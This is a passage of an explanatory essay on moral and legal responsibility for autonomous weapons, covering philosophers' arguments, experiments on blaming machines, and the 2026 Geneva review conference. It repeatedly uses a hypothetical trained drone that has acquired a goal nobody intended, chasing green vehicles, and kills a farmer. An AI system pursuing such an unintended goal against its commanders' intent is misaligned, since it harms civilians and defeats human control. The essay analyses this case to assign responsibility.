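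He compares these machines to child soldiers, who are not fully under their commanders' control but are too young to answer for what they do. He concludes that using such weapons is unfair either to the people they may kill or to the officer who takes the blame.

Sparrow's argument depends heavily on what "autonomous" means. He considers an agent autonomous if its actions originate in it and reflect its own ends, and fully autonomous if it has also chosen those ends by reasoning. He says existing weapons are still like other long-range weapons that may go astray. The trained drone has acquired a goal that nobody gave it, but it can't reason about that goal. His argument therefore doesn't show that nobody is responsible for the farmer's death.

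Even if the machine Sparrow imagines chose to kill, other people could still be responsible. Someone who hires a killer is responsible for the murder, although the killer chose to commit it. Sparrow could reply that the client wanted the victim dead, whereas the commander who deployed the machine didn't want anyone to bomb prisoners. But a commander who sends out a soldier with a record of murdering prisoners is also to blame, because he risked other people's lives. Responsibility is hard to assign when the risk was small and everyone took reasonable care.

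Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller think we can accept some killings for which nobody is responsible. Cogley summarises their view in *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*. If engineers rightly build a bridge to withstand the worst rain in 500 years, and the worst in 1,000 years brings it down, nobody is to blame. Similarly, an army may use autonomous weapons, even though some of the deaths will be nobody's fault, if the weapons endanger civilians less than an all-human army would and the risk is as low as technology allows.

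Cogley objects that this reasoning would excuse too much. If an army trained a battalion so well that it met both conditions, and one of its soldiers still committed a war crime, we would want to punish that soldier, however low the overall risk was. This is a good objection for weapons that make the kind of choices a soldier makes, but it has little force for the trained drone, which is much more like the bridge.

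### Machine guilt

Sparrow's third candidate was the machine, and Cogley argues that future military robots could deserve blame and something very like punishment. To tell combatants from civilians in new situations, a robot will have to learn from its mistakes, and people learn about moral mistakes largely from other people's criticism. Cogley therefore proposes that engineers give the robot *machine guilt*, a state that need not involve any feeling but that represents what the robot did wrong and how serious it was, and changes how it assesses such actions in future.

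Blame has several functions, including marking an action as wrong and getting the wrongdoer to acknowledge it. Cogley concludes that a robot deserves blame if it can do wrong, acknowledge it and change, because blaming it then achieves what blaming a person achieves. He admits that punishment, strictly speaking, has to harm someone, so he writes *punishment\** for destroying or disabling a robot in a way that expresses condemnation. This could teach the robot, and others, not to repeat the act. He suspects that if we still feel something is missing because the robot isn't in pain, we merely enjoy hurting wrongdoers.

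But Cogley may have shown only that we have reason to correct such robots. When engineers retrain the trained drone after the tractor strike, they give it examples of green tractors and lower its score for hitting them. Condemning it as well would not affect how its network changes. Condemnation could help correct a robot that learned from spoken criticism, because it would give the robot information. Even then, the farmer's family might reasonably say that a better robot is not what they were owed. The expendable drone raises a simpler difficulty, because it destroys itself in the strike and cannot be punished afterwards.

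Cogley thinks that, along with the robot, programmers and commanders who acted wrongly should be punished in proportion to their responsibility. In practice, though, a company under investigation would have an interest in blaming the robot instead of people, because it could switch the robot off and replace it.

### Killing for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) argue in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* that something would be wrong with using machines to kill even if they chose their targets as well as conscientious soldiers do, because a machine can't kill for the right reasons.

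Purves and colleagues support this with two examples of soldiers. One is a racist who fights in a just war and follows its rules, but kills because he hates the enemy's ethnic group. The other is a sociopath who is unmoved by moral considerations. Most of us would be uneasy about sending either man to war, even if he never shot anyone he shouldn't. An army may be unable to keep out every sociopath, but recruiting large numbers of them as a policy would be much worse. They argue that an army of autonomous weapons would be like an army of those recruits.

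Purves and colleagues reject Sparrow's assumption that an advanced machine would have desires, beliefs and values that could give it reasons. They think that acting for a reason requires something more, such as taking a consideration to count in favour of what one does. Cogley replies that they have an outdated picture of AI, in which programs follow rules that someone wrote in advance. A chess program that has learned to play well becomes sensitive to such things as the safety of its king, and a person can recoil from cruelty to a puppy without deliberating first. These examples show that sensitivity to reasons need not involve explicit reasoning, but they don't settle the point in dispute, which is whether the chess program takes the safety of its king to be a reason for anything.

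Purves and colleagues accept an awkward consequence of this argument. An ordinary landmine kills whoever steps on it, without choosing anyone. A more advanced mine that could recognise children and spare them would be choosing whom to kill, and without the right reasons, so it is open to a serious objection that doesn't apply to the ordinary mine. They answer that other considerations can outweigh this objection, and that the advanced mine may be better overall. They say the same about autonomous weapons in general, if these turned out to be morally much better than human soldiers. But it is hard to see why sparing the children should count against the mine even slightly.

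If the homing drone has no reasons, it resembles an artillery shell more than a sociopath, and we judge the use of a shell by the reasons of the people who fired it. A sociopath is disturbing partly because he is a person and could have been expected to care. The argument therefore works best for a machine that is enough of an agent to make decisions but not to have reasons for them. It isn't clear that such a machine could exist, although the language-directed drone may come closest.

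*Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, a short reply accepted by *Res Publica*, rejects the argument. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, two of whom were among the argument's original proponents, acknowledge that critics have had difficulty explaining why it should matter much whether a machine or a human kills a soldier. Heller (2023), in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, challenges an idea he finds central to nearly every critique, that these weapons are unacceptable because they aren't human.

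### Who does the killing?

In a later paper, *Robots and respect*, Sparrow (2016) considers the matter from the victim's side. He starts from the philosopher Thomas Nagel's view that even in war we must treat an enemy as a person. Whatever we do to him intentionally should be aimed at him as someone who could recognise himself as its object. When an autonomous weapon decides to attack, no human being stands in this relationship to the target. In a sense nobody decides that he should die, which seems profoundly disrespectful.

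Sparrow sees that this argument works only if the robot itself does the killing. If the robot is a tool, the relationship that matters is between the officer and the people he uses it to kill. The officer doesn't know who they will be, but neither does an officer who fires a cruise missile at map coordinates 1,000 kilometres away, or a soldier who lays a mine. When the soldier lays the mine, it isn't even settled who the victim will be. People who think missiles and mines are disrespectful too can accept the comparison and condemn all these weapons, but then they are no longer objecting to autonomy.

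Sparrow therefore appeals to convention instead. Mutilating a dead soldier is a war crime because of what it expresses, even though it doesn't hurt him, and societies differ over what counts as mutilation. In surveys, the public is strongly hostile to robots that kill people. Sparrow takes this to mean that most people already see sending one as an expression of contempt, which he thinks is enough to justify a ban. He concedes that this case is much weaker than critics of these weapons might like.

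It may be weaker still, because the hostility could depend on the assumption he has just abandoned. If people object to killer robots because they imagine the machine deciding who dies, they might object less once they thought of it as the officer's tool. The convention could survive this change, just as people who don't believe the dead can mind still respect them. But then someone has to find out what people object to, and a survey that measures only hostility can't show that.

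People under attack can't easily think of the drone as a mere tool. In *The Combatant's Stance*, Ohlin (2016) argues that soldiers who face a sophisticated autonomous weapon have to interpret it as they would a human opponent, which is close to taking Dennett's intentional stance. As Ohlin agrees, it doesn't follow that the weapon is a combatant in the legal sense, with a soldier's duties, or that its commander is any less responsible. The truck driver may have to outwit the drone as if it were a hunter, but he can't surrender to it unless someone built it to recognise surrender. Whoever launched it without that ability should have considered this beforehand.

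### A pilot, a drone and an AI

Philosophers disagree about whether a machine can deserve blame, but many people are prepared to blame one. In *AI in the Sky*, Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz tested this with a story based on the film *Eye in the Sky*. Commanders have approved a missile strike on terrorists who are preparing a suicide bombing, but just before the launch a child enters the area the missile would hit. In the first study, 720 people recruited online read one of six versions, in which a human pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI either launched the missile or cancelled the strike. They judged whether the decision was morally wrong and rated how much blame the pilot, drone or AI deserved, from 0 to 100.

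When explaining their answers, 51 per cent of participants who read about the drone and 29 per cent of those who read about the AI denied that the machine could be a moral agent, with remarks such as "it's a machine". The researchers left these people out of the main analysis. Most of them had given the machine little or no blame.

The rest judged the pilot and the machines differently:

| | Wrong to cancel | Wrong to launch |
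|---|---|---|
| Human pilot | 26% | 15% |
| Drone or AI | 20% | 28% |

Blame followed the same pattern. After the researchers adjusted for overall differences between the agents and between the two decisions, the pilot got 7.2 points more blame for cancelling than for launching, while the machines got 7.2 points less. The effect was small, but it appeared again, at 9.6 points, in a second study of 549 people that compared the pilot with the AI.

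People held the machines and the human pilot to the same standard. When the researchers asked beforehand what each agent should do, 80 to 83 per cent favoured launching in every case. Malle and colleagues think the difference in blame lies in the excuses people accept. The pilot could say he was following orders, which made launching easier to justify and cancelling harder. The machines seemed further outside the chain of command.

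A third study, of 556 people, gave some support to this. When the story called the drone "autonomous" only once, the difference between it and the pilot was no longer statistically significant. Some versions of the story also gave the pilot full authority to decide. Participants blamed an ordinary pilot over 20 points more for cancelling than for launching, but a pilot with full authority only 8.5 points more, although this result fell just short of statistical significance.

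So a single adjective may have affected whom people blamed. But each participant rated only one agent, so we can't tell whether blaming the drone made them blame its commanders less. The story also described a decision in a dilemma, and people might judge a drone that mistook a tractor for a truck more like a faulty machine.

In an experiment that Cogley describes, a robot called Robovie, which the experimenters secretly controlled, insisted that participants had found only five objects in a game when they had found more than the seven they needed. Many of them argued with it. Afterwards, 65 per cent held Robovie accountable to some degree, whereas nobody held a vending machine accountable. This is evidence that people readily blame robots, but it does not show whether Robovie deserved blame.

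### Where the law looks for intention

Criminal courts look for the mental element of a war crime in human beings. The International Criminal Court can try only people, and under its statute a person is normally guilty only if he acted with intent and knowledge. He must have meant to do what he did, and either meant to cause the result or known that it would follow in the ordinary course of events. Motive makes little difference to guilt. An operator who deliberately attacks a farmer commits a crime whether he does it out of hatred or to please his commander.

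A commander may also be guilty if he should have known that his troops were committing crimes and did nothing to stop them. This rule is hard to apply to drones because it requires a crime by a subordinate, and a drone can't commit one. A prosecutor would have to treat the drone as a weapon and ask what the commander intended and knew.

The same holds for the principle of distinction, which forbids combatants to make civilians the object of attack. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that this duty falls on those who use the weapon, so the common objection that autonomous weapons can't reliably tell civilians from soldiers misunderstands the principle. How well the weapon distinguishes still matters, because it determines where and when they can use it lawfully.

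Principle (b) of the 2019 guiding principles requires that people retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, since "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". Sparrow agrees that machines can't be accountable, but he worries that no person can fairly be held accountable either. The principle doesn't resolve this worry, because it doesn't specify which person should be accountable.

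The United States answers partly by describing autonomy as a way of carrying out a commander's intent. The Pentagon's directive requires autonomous weapons to act consistently with the intentions of commanders and operators, and otherwise to break off the attack or ask an operator. On this description, the drone needs no intentions of its own, and the commander's intentions explain why it attacked. This seems right for the homing drone and the planning drone, at least while they work properly.

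### A goal that nobody intended

The description fails for the trained drone, because chasing green things was never anybody's intention. The drone can't break off the attack on the ground that it conflicts with the commander's intent, because nothing on board represents that intent. Investigators would have to ask what each person knew:

- If the developers saw in tests that the drone chased green tractors and concealed it, they knowingly put farmers at risk, and the operator may be blameless.
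- If they never tested it with anything green except trucks, they may have been negligent.
- If they warned the army and the commander still sent the drone over farmland, most of the blame is his.
- If everyone tested it as carefully as they reasonably could, the death may have been an accident.

Only the first and third cases come close to being war crimes, and even they might not qualify. For the International Criminal Court, knowledge means near certainty, so awareness of a modest risk is not enough. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia was stricter with defendants and could convict them for reckless attacks on civilians, but not for negligent ones.

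A small risk per flight also matters more for a commander than for an operator. If the drone strikes the wrong vehicle on 2 per cent of its flights, an operator who launches it once can be 98 per cent confident that no farmer will die. If the commander authorises 200 flights, the probability of at least one wrong strike is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98 per cent. He still doesn't intend to kill a farmer, but he can't claim that he didn't expect it to happen. He therefore bears more responsibility for the policy than any of the operators, and anyone who knew the figure and didn't pass it on bears even more.

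The gap in criminal law exists whether or not the drone has motivation, because it comes from the law's focus on intention. The same gap exists for human mistakes. In 2015 an American aircrew attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, after mistaking it for a Taliban-held building, and killed at least 42 people. The American military disciplined 16 people but concluded that the attack was not a war crime, because nobody had intended to hit a hospital.

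Trained systems may widen the gap, because a goal that nobody intended can go unnoticed until the drone first encounters a tractor. But someone can owe the farmer's family an explanation and compensation even if nobody is guilty of a crime. A state can be responsible when no individual is. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* quotes the expert group's 2022 report, which confirmed that states are internationally responsible for their wrongful acts, including any that involve these weapons.

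### Geneva, November 2026

States have not yet decided whether to accept more specific duties. The expert group in Geneva adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript, and passed it to the Seventh Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The conference ran from 16 November into the early hours of Saturday 21 November.

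Because the 128 member states decide by consensus, any one of them can block a proposal. The legal news service Jurist reported that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol, and that campaigners counted 98 states that supported a protocol or were open to negotiating one. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons.

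The states gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. The conference's president, Julien Thöni, explained in The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) that the mandate is to "elaborate" an instrument because some states had objected to the word "negotiate". He expected the work to establish which weapons the laws of war already forbid and which states could regulate instead. The Swiss government called the outcome a significant step forward, while the Stop Killer Robots coalition called it watered-down. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted that states had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. The states will not decide whether the instrument is binding until the drafting is finished.
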